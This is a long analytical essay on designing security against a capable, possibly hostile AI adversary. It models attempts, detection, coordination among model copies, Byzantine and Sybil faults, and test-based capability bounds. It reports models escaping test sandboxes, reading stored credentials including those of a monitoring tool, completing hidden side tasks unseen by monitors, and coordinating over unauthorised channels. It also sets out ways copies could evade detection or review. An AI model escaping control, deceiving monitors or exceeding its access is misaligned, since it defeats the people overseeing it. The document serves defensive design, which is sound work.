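Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and point out how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events. The writer Scott Alexander replies that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought human abilities at such tasks anywhere near the maximum. In a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that teams with fairly simple tools can already forecast almost as well as the available data permit.

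The prediction about persuasion matters less to a security designer than it might seem, because an attacker rarely needs employees to act against their own interests. For example, an employee who resets a password for a convincing caller believes they are doing their job. RAND's experts already expected human OC3 teams to succeed at deceiving staff, so an AI that is only as good as those teams can obtain a lot of access this way.

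The company incidents of 2026 add little evidence on this point, since they mainly involved computer systems. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include models that steered a human coworker or coached a human proxy. These cases are evidence that a model may try to work through people, but there are too few of them to establish how often people would go along with it.

#### Trade

An adversary can also buy access without deceiving anyone about what it wants. Suppose it can sell expert work at $100 an hour and the tokens cost it $23 an hour, as in the middle row of the earlier price table. After about 13,000 hours of work, it would have made a profit of $1 million, the budget RAND gives an OC3 operation. It could spend the money on servers or pay people to deliver packages and install equipment.

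To build up a budget by selling its work, the adversary needs customers, a way to receive payment and tokens that nobody else rations. A model confined to a company's network starts with none of these, so trade can only expand access that a model already has. None of the incidents described here tested whether a model could build up a budget this way, and the $100 price might fall if many AI systems offered the same work.

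#### Undiscovered flaws

The evidence from 2026 bears most directly on software flaws. OpenAI's statement attributes the July incident partly to previously unknown flaws and reports that the models spent a substantial amount of compute on getting internet access. In that case, compute and skill made up for access the company had withheld. One break-in also led to more access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. A designer who counts on monitoring as an outside limit should check that the monitor isn't among the things the adversary can obtain.

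The incident is not evidence for or against Barak and Edelman's main claim, because the models were pursuing the narrow, short-term goal of finding the answers to the test. Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, which fits the picture of people defending themselves with AI tools, although they did so only after the models had broken in.

The failures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments weaken another claim in the follow-up essay, that controlling AI without relying on its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that closing a connection left open by mistake takes no scientific breakthrough, but these two companies have more money and expertise for this work than most organisations. The models in OpenAI's test also had reduced safeguards, so that the test could measure their full hacking ability, but a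 designer planning for an adversary can't count on safeguards.

It is therefore safest to assume that a highly capable model can get past any barrier made only of ordinary, unverified software. Removing the network connection makes an attack much harder, although RAND's experts thought an OC5 operation would probably still succeed. An AI without such an operation's agents and hardware would have to recruit or deceive someone who can enter the building, and its chance of success is much harder to estimate than its skill with software.

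## The number of attempts

An adversary that fails to talk one guard into opening a door can try another guard, or the same guard on a different day. A low chance of success per attempt therefore protects the building only if something limits the number of attempts. An attempt here means one try at the target, no matter how many tokens the adversary uses to prepare it.

### The chance of at least one success

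Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the adversary has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, 63 percent within 10,000 and 95 percent within 30,000. A person who makes one attempt a minute needs about four working weeks to make 10,000, while a program that makes ten a second needs 17 minutes.

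This formula assumes that attempts are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance of at least one success is at most n × p, provided that no attempt has a better chance than p, including late attempts that use everything the adversary has learned. For 100 attempts with a 1 in 10,000 chance each, this cruder bound is 1 percent, almost the same as the formula's result. For 10,000 attempts it is 100 percent, which rules nothing out, so a designer who relies on the bound has to keep n far below 1/p.

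### Why real attempts are not independent

Repeating an attack doesn't help if the same obstacle stops every attempt. Suppose half of all companies have fixed a certain flaw, so attempts to exploit it there always fail, and that each attempt at the other companies has a 20 percent chance of success. The average success rate is 10 percent. According to the formula, an adversary would have a 99.5 percent chance of breaking into a randomly chosen company within 50 attempts, but the true chance is just under 50 percent.

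Measurements of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model reads, show the same pattern. The first two rows below come from an Anthropic benchmark quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). The third comes from VentureBeat's report on a different test, in which the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Measured success in repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
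|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.99% |

All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. Differences between targets probably explain much of the shortfall in the table, because the formula overstates the average chance of success whenever p varies across targets.

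Differences between targets also affect how quickly repeated attempts succeed. If every target has the same p, each halving of the share of targets still unbroken takes the same number of further attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that when p varies between targets, this share can instead shrink in proportion to n^(−α), where a small α means that many targets are very hard. If α is 0.5, halving the share requires quadrupling the total number of attempts. This slower decline does not protect easy targets, which still fall early.

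Learning has the opposite effect. A lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief can find the digits one at a time in at most 40 tries. An adversary more able than people may notice feedback that people miss, so a value of p based on human attempts can be far too low. Willison (2026) similarly notes that an AI assistant's resistance to 6,000 attempts to trick it doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

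### Online and offline attempts

An online attempt needs a response from the real target, so the defender can count attempts and refuse further ones. An offline attempt runs on a copy that the adversary controls, and only the adversary's compute limits the number of offline attempts.

Passwords show how much the number of attempts matters. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 digital identity guidelines, requires a service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values, so 100 guesses have about a 1 in 2 billion chance of success.

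Now suppose the adversary steals the service's file of password hashes. It can then hash its own guesses and look for a match without contacting the service. At an illustrative 10 billion guesses a second, it can try every eight-letter password in 21 seconds. NIST therefore requires a hashing method that makes each guess take more computation. If the method allows only 10,000 guesses a second on one machine, the search takes 242 days, but an adversary with a thousand machines still finishes in six hours. NIST also recommends adding a secret key to the calculation and storing it separately in protected hardware, which is a better defence because the adversary can't test guesses offline without the key.

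The lockout also applies to each account separately, so an adversary can make more guesses by attacking more accounts. NIST explains the figure of 100 with the example of a random six-digit code, which an adversary would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing within 100 attempts. An adversary that already has the passwords for 10,000 accounts that also require such a code can make 100 guesses at each, which gives it a 63 percent chance of entering at least one.

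The count also restarts when the real user logs in. An adversary could make 99 guesses between logins, and after 1,000 logins it would have about a 9 percent chance of having guessed a code. A designer who wants to bound n has to count failures across all accounts and the whole period the guarantee covers. But a stricter limit lets anyone lock out the real user with a few deliberate mistakes.

A firm limit on n gives a reliable bound only if the estimate of p is accurate. NIST requires fingerprint and face readers to accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons. With at most 100 consecutive failures allowed, the bound n × p is 1 percent. But that error rate is for impostors who make no effort to imitate the user. For fake fingerprints and masks, NIST recommends only that a reader accept fewer than 7 percent. At 7 percent, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed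 about half the time, which is one reason NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device.

#### Rehearsal

An adversary can also use offline attempts to prepare an online one. For example, a model can test an exploit on its own copy of a program before attacking the target. The defender's limit on online attempts then hinders the adversary only where the target differs from the copy.

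Those differences can matter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the results of actions, explains that errors can build up over a long simulated plan and that a planner tends to pick actions whose results the simulation predicts too optimistically. An adversary that tests a thousand plans on a poor copy may therefore choose the one that best exploits the copy's mistakes.

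OpenAI had trouble with inaccurate copies when it tried to forecast how its own models would behave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model and counting how often it misbehaves. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that one kind of misbehaviour occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 when the forecast was 1.7, mainly because the simulation differed from the live system. An outsider copying a stranger's network would presumably do worse.

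An insider might do much better. To simulate a model's coding sessions, OpenAI gave its simulator the code repository, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to other sources. A program then did barely better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones. Read access alone can therefore help an adversary as much as many extra attempts would.

### How detection limits attempts

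A defender who recognises a hostile attempt can end the campaign long before any lockout. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability d, the defender catches the adversary and stops it permanently. Otherwise the adversary tries again.

The first attempt succeeds with probability p. For the second to succeed, the first must have neither succeeded nor led to capture, so the probability is (1 − p − d) × p. Adding up all possible attempts gives

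p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p / (p + d).

If each attempt has a probability of success p of 0.0001 and a probability of detection d of 0.01, the adversary succeeds before the defender catches it about 1 percent of the time, however many attempts it is willing to make. The average campaign lasts 99 attempts. A defender who misses 99 percent of attempts can still be well protected, because success is a hundred times rarer than detection.

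This protection disappears if failures look like ordinary errors, such as mistyped passwords or program crashes. If d falls to 0.0001, the adversary's chance rises to 50 percent. A careful adversary chooses attempts with a high ratio of p to d, even if p is low. The designer therefore has to estimate d for attempts designed to look innocent, which is harder than measuring how often a monitor catches careless ones.

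Detection limits the number of attempts only if someone acts on it. A reader's comment under Schneier's post cites tests of whether Claude Opus 5 could complete a hidden side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. The model succeeded in 4 to 5 percent of cases in one evaluation and 1 percent in another. At a 5 percent success rate, the model would have a 5 percent chance of ever succeeding if a company caught every failure and withdrew the model after the first. If nobody acted on the failures, it would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent tries.

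Banning an account has the same weakness if the adversary can open another one. If each campaign has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 campaigns give the adversary a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ending one session of a model that works inside a company achieves little if the company restarts the model a minute later with the same permissions.

### What happens over thousands of attempts

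*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in a set of mathematics and programming tasks, and measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once. On a set of real software bugs, coverage rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250.

Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 percent of programming problems in one attempt and 7.1 percent within 10,000 attempts. It would have solved 86 percent within 10,000 if every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success. Models from the older Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

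Coverage also counts successes that the model can't identify. On one set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Of the automatic methods for choosing an answer, the one that gained most over the same range rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. As on HealthBench, the benefit of many attempts depends on having a way to pick out the good ones.

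These models are long out of date, but the results remain useful for checking forecasts. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often follows the curve

c ≈ exp(a × kᵇ),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve drawn through the two results for software bugs reaches 80 percent after about 24,000 attempts, roughly a hundred times as many as anyone made in that experiment.

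*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows how risky such an extrapolation is. Consider one problem that the model can never solve and another that it solves once in 1,000 attempts on average. The model will almost always fail all 16 of its first attempts at either problem, but within 1,000 attempts it will probably solve the second. Singh and Singh prove that results from 16 attempts per problem, even on an unlimited number of problems, generally narrow the failure rate at 1,000 attempts only to a range. In four sets of results from Brown and colleagues' data, the top of that range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the bottom.

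More attempts per problem narrow the range, though not always by much. A forecaster can also assume a particular spread of success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits such a spread and averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it. Singh and Singh tested a forecast of this kind on school mathematics problems. Under one method of estimating very small probabilities, it understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. That error would overstate an adversary's strength, which is safer than understating it, but other errors could understate it.

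### Forecasting rare outputs

Companies that run AI models face the same problem on a larger scale, because a model may answer billions of requests. Each request is a chance for a user to obtain something dangerous, or for a model with its own aims to act on them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such events from tests in which nothing went wrong. They estimate the probability that each test request produces a given harmful output, even when it is tiny. They then convert each probability p into a score,

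ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to how rare they are among the requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest request in a much larger number.

To see what the line implies, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes that it halves again with every tenfold increase. The forecast is then 1 in 100 for 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 for 100,000. For the chance that any request at all produces the output, Jones and colleagues use the repeated-attempt formula with a different p for each request:

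1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had evaluated. They also assumed that later requests would be of the same kind, and that no adversary would adapt its requests to the model's answers.

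Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found larger problems on real user messages marked as toxic. For all eleven models tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. One cause of such errors is a rare type of request that the small test misses. In another experiment, 0.32 percent of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one.

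Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst results are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments, but the language models had at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model may learn to score better on the measure of risk without becoming safer.

Another approach is to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal processing so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the change. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give counts as one thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also asked unaltered models 313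 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

Researchers without access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the prompts with the most extreme answers, searches near them for prompts with still more extreme answers, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Three stages of 1 in 10 each, for example, give 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The results apply only to prompts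 drawn the way Eshra and colleagues chose, and they don't predict how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

OpenAI's replayed conversations are closer to ordinary use, but the company can't expect them to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 5,000 times a day. An adversary that looks for the messages most likely to trigger that behaviour could succeed far more often than once in 200,000 attempts.

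## Coordination among copies

Suppose a company cuts off any AI agent after 100 failed attempts at a protected system, and each attempt has a one in a million chance of success. A single hostile agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in. If a thousand agents pursue the same aim, they can make 100,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one gets in is about 10 percent. The company's limit applies to each instance, or running copy, but a security guarantee needs a limit on the total attempts by all the instances working together.

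Many instances count as one adversary when they share an aim and have a way to coordinate their actions. Coordination combines their attempts, knowledge and access, but it doesn't increase the adversary's compute, since all the instances draw on the same chips and tokens.

### What copies share

Instances of one model have the same weights, so they have the same skills and the same tendencies from training. They often share context too, such as the developer's instructions or a code repository. But each instance normally works in its own conversation and can't see what the others have read or reasoned, except through messages and shared files.

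Identical weights make instances behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen chose the same name for their code branch.

Identical weights don't guarantee a common aim, though. In another of the company's experiments, three instances of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon sabotaged one another by locking each other's accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

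Copies can share an aim because an operator gives them all the same instructions, because they were trained to have it, or because many of them read the same thing while they work. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that one feature of a shared environment could make all the agents in it hostile at once, even if none of them had a hostile plan before. A designer who has evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal still needs to consider this.

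### Coordination without messages

Copies with a common aim may be able to coordinate without communicating. People who can't talk to each other often coordinate by picking the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Copies of a model have an advantage over people here, because the same option is likely to stand out to each of them.

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents, all running the same model, decided separately whether to take part in a task. The ideal turnout was a third of the group. Each prompt also contained a long random number as an irrelevant identifier. When all four agents saw the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 91 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash's groups 88 percent.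 Independent choices at the same rates would have produced unanimity about 20 percent of the time.

The choices fitted a simple rule of taking part if the identifier lay in the lowest third of its range. An explicit instruction to choose at random and independently reduced unanimity only to 61 and 69 percent. These agents weren't trying to evade anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a hostile model could hide such a rule, but it shows that cutting the messages between copies doesn't make their choices independent.

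Copies could also use a shared signal to act at the same time, which would make detection less protective. In the earlier example, each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a 1 in 100 chance of capture, so an adversary that made one attempt after another had about a 1 percent chance of succeeding before capture. If a thousand copies each make one attempt in the same second, the defender can't stop the rest after catching the first, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 9.5 percent, assuming the attempts are independent.

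Dividing up work is harder because the copies have to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave nine agents a choice between two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. All the agents saw the same record of a successful request to the larger server. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose that server, so it completed six jobs and the smaller one went unused. If each agent had picked the larger server with 74 percent probability, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

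Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction about how to use it, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 6 jobs to 7.25 but made no difference for Haiku. A designer can't count on copies interfering with each other, because an instance number or a file name may be enough for them to split up the work.

### Ten machines and four copies

Many systems guard against a corrupted machine by requiring several machines to agree. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different machines. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without digital signatures, agreement despite f such faults requires at least 3f + 1 machines, so a group of ten can tolerate up to three faulty ones. *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems* gives one third as the known upper bound on the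 share of faulty machines for many distributed algorithms. Signatures raise the limit in some networks, but not where messages can be delayed indefinitely.

For example, ten machines might vote on whether to pay or cancel an order. Three may never answer, so the system has to act on seven matching votes. Any two groups of seven share at least four machines. If at most three machines are faulty, at least one of those four is honest. An honest machine votes only once, so the system can't collect seven votes to pay and seven votes to cancel.

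Four faulty machines out of ten can make the system both pay and cancel the same order. Suppose three honest machines vote to pay and the other three vote to cancel. The four faulty machines send "pay" votes to the first group and "cancel" votes to the second. Each group then counts seven votes for its own side, which is enough to act, so the first group pays the order and the second cancels it.

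Four copies of one model, each on its own machine, can do this if they act together. Suppose each machine has a 5 percent chance of being hostile. If these chances are independent, the probability that four or more of the ten are hostile is about 1 in 1,000. If four of the machines run the same model and always turn hostile together, that probability is at least 1 in 20. A designer who wants the system to survive the loss of any one model should run each model on no more than three of the ten machines, which requires at least four different models.

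### Failures with a shared cause

Copies can also defeat a group of checkers without a plan, by making the same mistake. Suppose five AI validators review every software change, and a harmful change gets through only if all five approve it. If an attacker can corrupt each validator with probability 0.1 and the outcomes are independent, all five fail with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a correction called the beta-factor model, because backup pumps can all fail in the same flood. In this model a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. If p is the failure probability of one component, the probability that all n fail is approximately

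βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

If a fifth of the failures have a shared cause, this gives 0.02 + 0.08⁵, or about 0.02, which is 2,000 times the figure for independent validators. The table shows the results for other values of β and for twice as many validators.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
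| 20 percent | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Even a 1 percent share removes nearly all the benefit of the last five validators. Making the validators more different from one another is therefore likely to be a better use of money than adding more copies.

Using validators from several developers may not be enough to prevent coordination. When Ezaki and colleagues compared models' answers on 64 specially designed identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models agreed in 91 to 95 percent of cases, against 53 percent expected by chance. This was an exploratory comparison on an artificial task, so a designer would have to measure agreement on the validators' actual work.

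### One bidder under two names

Mechanism designers study a related problem, where one participant pretends to be several. In the single-item auction, a bidder acting alone gains nothing by using a second name. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows that a bidder can gain from false names when the auction sells several items and accepts bids on combinations.

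The standard rule for such auctions is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It gives the items to the bidders whose bids add up to the highest total, and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the others:

payment = (the others' best total without this bidder) − (the others' total in the actual result).

If each bidder uses only one name, honest bidding is always the best strategy. Suppose a rival bids 8 for a pair of items and nothing for either one alone, while another bidder values the pair at 10. Under one name, this bidder bids 10 and wins both items. The winner pays the value that others lose because it took part, which is 8, since the rival would otherwise have received the pair. The winner therefore gains 2.

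Now the bidder enters under two names, A and B. A bids 8 for the first item and B bids 8 for the second. Their total of 16 beats the rival's 8, so each name wins its item. Without A, the others' best total would be 8, either from giving the pair to the rival or from giving the second item to B. With A, the others' total is also 8, because B receives the second item. A therefore pays 8 − 8 = 0, and by the same reasoning B pays nothing. The bidder gets the pair free and gains 10.

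The trick can lose the bidder money if it has misjudged the competition. If two more bidders had each offered 7 for one of the items, A and B would have paid 7 each, or 14 for a pair worth 10. A well-informed adversary runs less risk of this.

Yokoo and colleagues also prove that no auction of this kind can always give the items to those who value them most and make false names useless. Suppose two people each want a different item and value it at 7, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. The two should win, since their values total 14. Either could lower their bid to just above 5 and still win, so an auction where lying never helps can't charge either of them much more than 5. A single bidder who values each item at 7 could pose as these two people and pay about 10 for the pair. To make that pointless, the auction must charge a bidder using one name no more than about 10.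 But then someone who values the items at 5.5 each, and so should lose to the rival, could claim to value them at 7 each, win the pair for about 10 and gain by lying.

VCG is safe from false-name bidding in some special cases, such as when all items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. In other cases, the designer has to give up some efficiency or make extra names hard to get.

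### What an extra identity costs

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers are separate participants. Without an authority to vouch for them, it can test this directly only by setting tasks that one participant couldn't complete alone. For example, it might send every newcomer a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine an hour to solve.

Requiring a puzzle solution for each identity ties up computing resources, but the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve. An adversary with ρ (rho) times the resources of that participant can therefore present at least ρ identities. For example, an adversary with a thousand chips can pass as a thousand owners of one chip each. The network must also test all newcomers at the same time. If it tests them one after another, the adversary can solve a puzzle, free its hardware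 and return under a new name as often as it likes.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones creates another weakness. If q members are enough to admit a newcomer, an adversary with q identities can admit as many more as it wants. Even a participant with minimal resources can obtain several identities if members don't coordinate their tests. With 100 honest members and a requirement of 20 vouchers, such a participant can visit five separate groups of 20 and obtain a different identity from each. A system that can tolerate faults in a third of its identities can then tolerate them in only a fifteenth of its actual participants.

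Douceur concludes that a large network can't prevent this in practice without some central authority. An AI company can be that authority for models running on its own servers, since it starts every instance and can issue each one a signed credential. Nobody can fill that role for downloaded models running on private hardware. The credential also proves only that two instances are separate, not that they have separate aims, so ten certified copies may still vote as a bloc.

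### How well agents worked together in 2026

In recent experiments, the difference between an agent team's results and a single agent's varied widely by task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had nine copies of a model, one manager and eight programmers, build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. With Mythos Preview, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's program. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap between the team and the single agent was only 3 points for the same model.

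On the sepsis task, team members tested the finished program less often than a single agent and were less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Across five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them.

Copies may still make effective accomplices. The teams neglected a goal that no member had been assigned, and a hostile operator could easily assign its goal to a lead agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically.

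*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

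These agents had competing goals, so they resemble a group of strangers more than a single adversary. The failures were also easy to fix. The Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had an added lead agent told to rank jobs by value. In a simulated clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate in booking urgent patients from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent.

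Anthropic tested cooperation on a task closer to an attack by giving 45 agents a shared forum and asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The Mythos Preview team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

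For searches like this, then, a limit on tokens probably captures most of what a team can do. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and can use one another's discoveries to decide where to look. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this. It reports that in the July incident, agents meant to work separately shared discoveries and divided up work through an unauthorised channel, although they sometimes disrupted one another.

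Newer models also seem to be getting better at pooling information. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Poor teamwork may therefore stop being a limit with the next model.

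### Full coordination or independence

A cautious designer treats all copies of a model as one adversary. The designer adds up their attempts and budgets, combines everything they can read or change, and assumes they can act at the same moment. Nobody then has to find out how the copies might communicate.

Assuming that copies of a model will coordinate can be expensive. If two copies have to approve a bank transfer, the designer must count their approvals as one and pay for a different kind of second check, such as a person or a simple program with fixed rules. Ten validators running the same model also count as one. The company may therefore lose much of the cheap checking that made the model attractive.

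Assuming independence avoids that expense but requires a lot of evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that five validators all fail together at most once in 100,000 cases, a company would need about 300,000 trials without a single joint failure. Those trials would also have to resemble real attacks. An adversary with its own copy of the validators' model can search offline for an input that deceives it, then use that input against all five, and tests on ordinary inputs could easily miss this weakness.

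A designer can sometimes create independence instead of measuring it. Ezaki and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol to pick about 1 percent of customer requests at random for human review. Out of 1,008 requests, it picked 17 of the 18 whose identifiers lay in the lowest hundredth of the range, and none of the other 990. Anyone who noticed the pattern and could choose identifiers could avoid review. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, four models each followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Ordinary software could make the selection directly, using random numbers that no copy of the model can predict, but copies that review the selected cases could still make the same mistakes.

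## Estimating the limits from tests and trends

A designer who has counted every chip, copy and attempt still needs to estimate the chance that one attempt succeeds. The obvious way is to give the model a similar task many times and measure how often it succeeds. We assume for now that the model tries its best each time, since deliberate underperformance is a separate problem.

A security guarantee depends on an upper bound on what the adversary can do, but a test mostly gives a lower bound. One success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure proves much less, because the model might succeed on another try, with more tokens, or with better elicitation (the prompting, tools and training that bring out its best performance).

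AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI received after publishing its results for an earlier version. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so it would have been wrong to treat the earlier failures as a limit on Mythos Preview.

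Some tests measure what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model, so the drop almost certainly reflects its choices. An adversary chooses its best available strategy, so a designer can't use 3.1 percent as the adversary's chance of escaping.

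### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails all of n independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 clean trials, the limit is therefore 1 percent. The same rule gives the 300,000 trials needed to check the five validators. For small n, the exact equation is more accurate. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated network, those failures rule out only success rates above 26 percent.

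The limit can also be wrong. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row, so a company that tests 20 such models should expect about one of them to fail every trial. For 99 percent confidence, the limit after n failures and no successes is about 4.6 / n instead of 3 / n. If exactly one trial succeeds, the 95 percent limit rises to about 4.7 / n.

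The number of trials required becomes impractical when the adversary can make many attempts. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over 10,000 attempts, the designer needs the chance of success on each attempt to be at most one in a million. Showing this takes about 3 million trials without a success. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the trials would cost about $500 million, and the company would have to repeat them for the next model.

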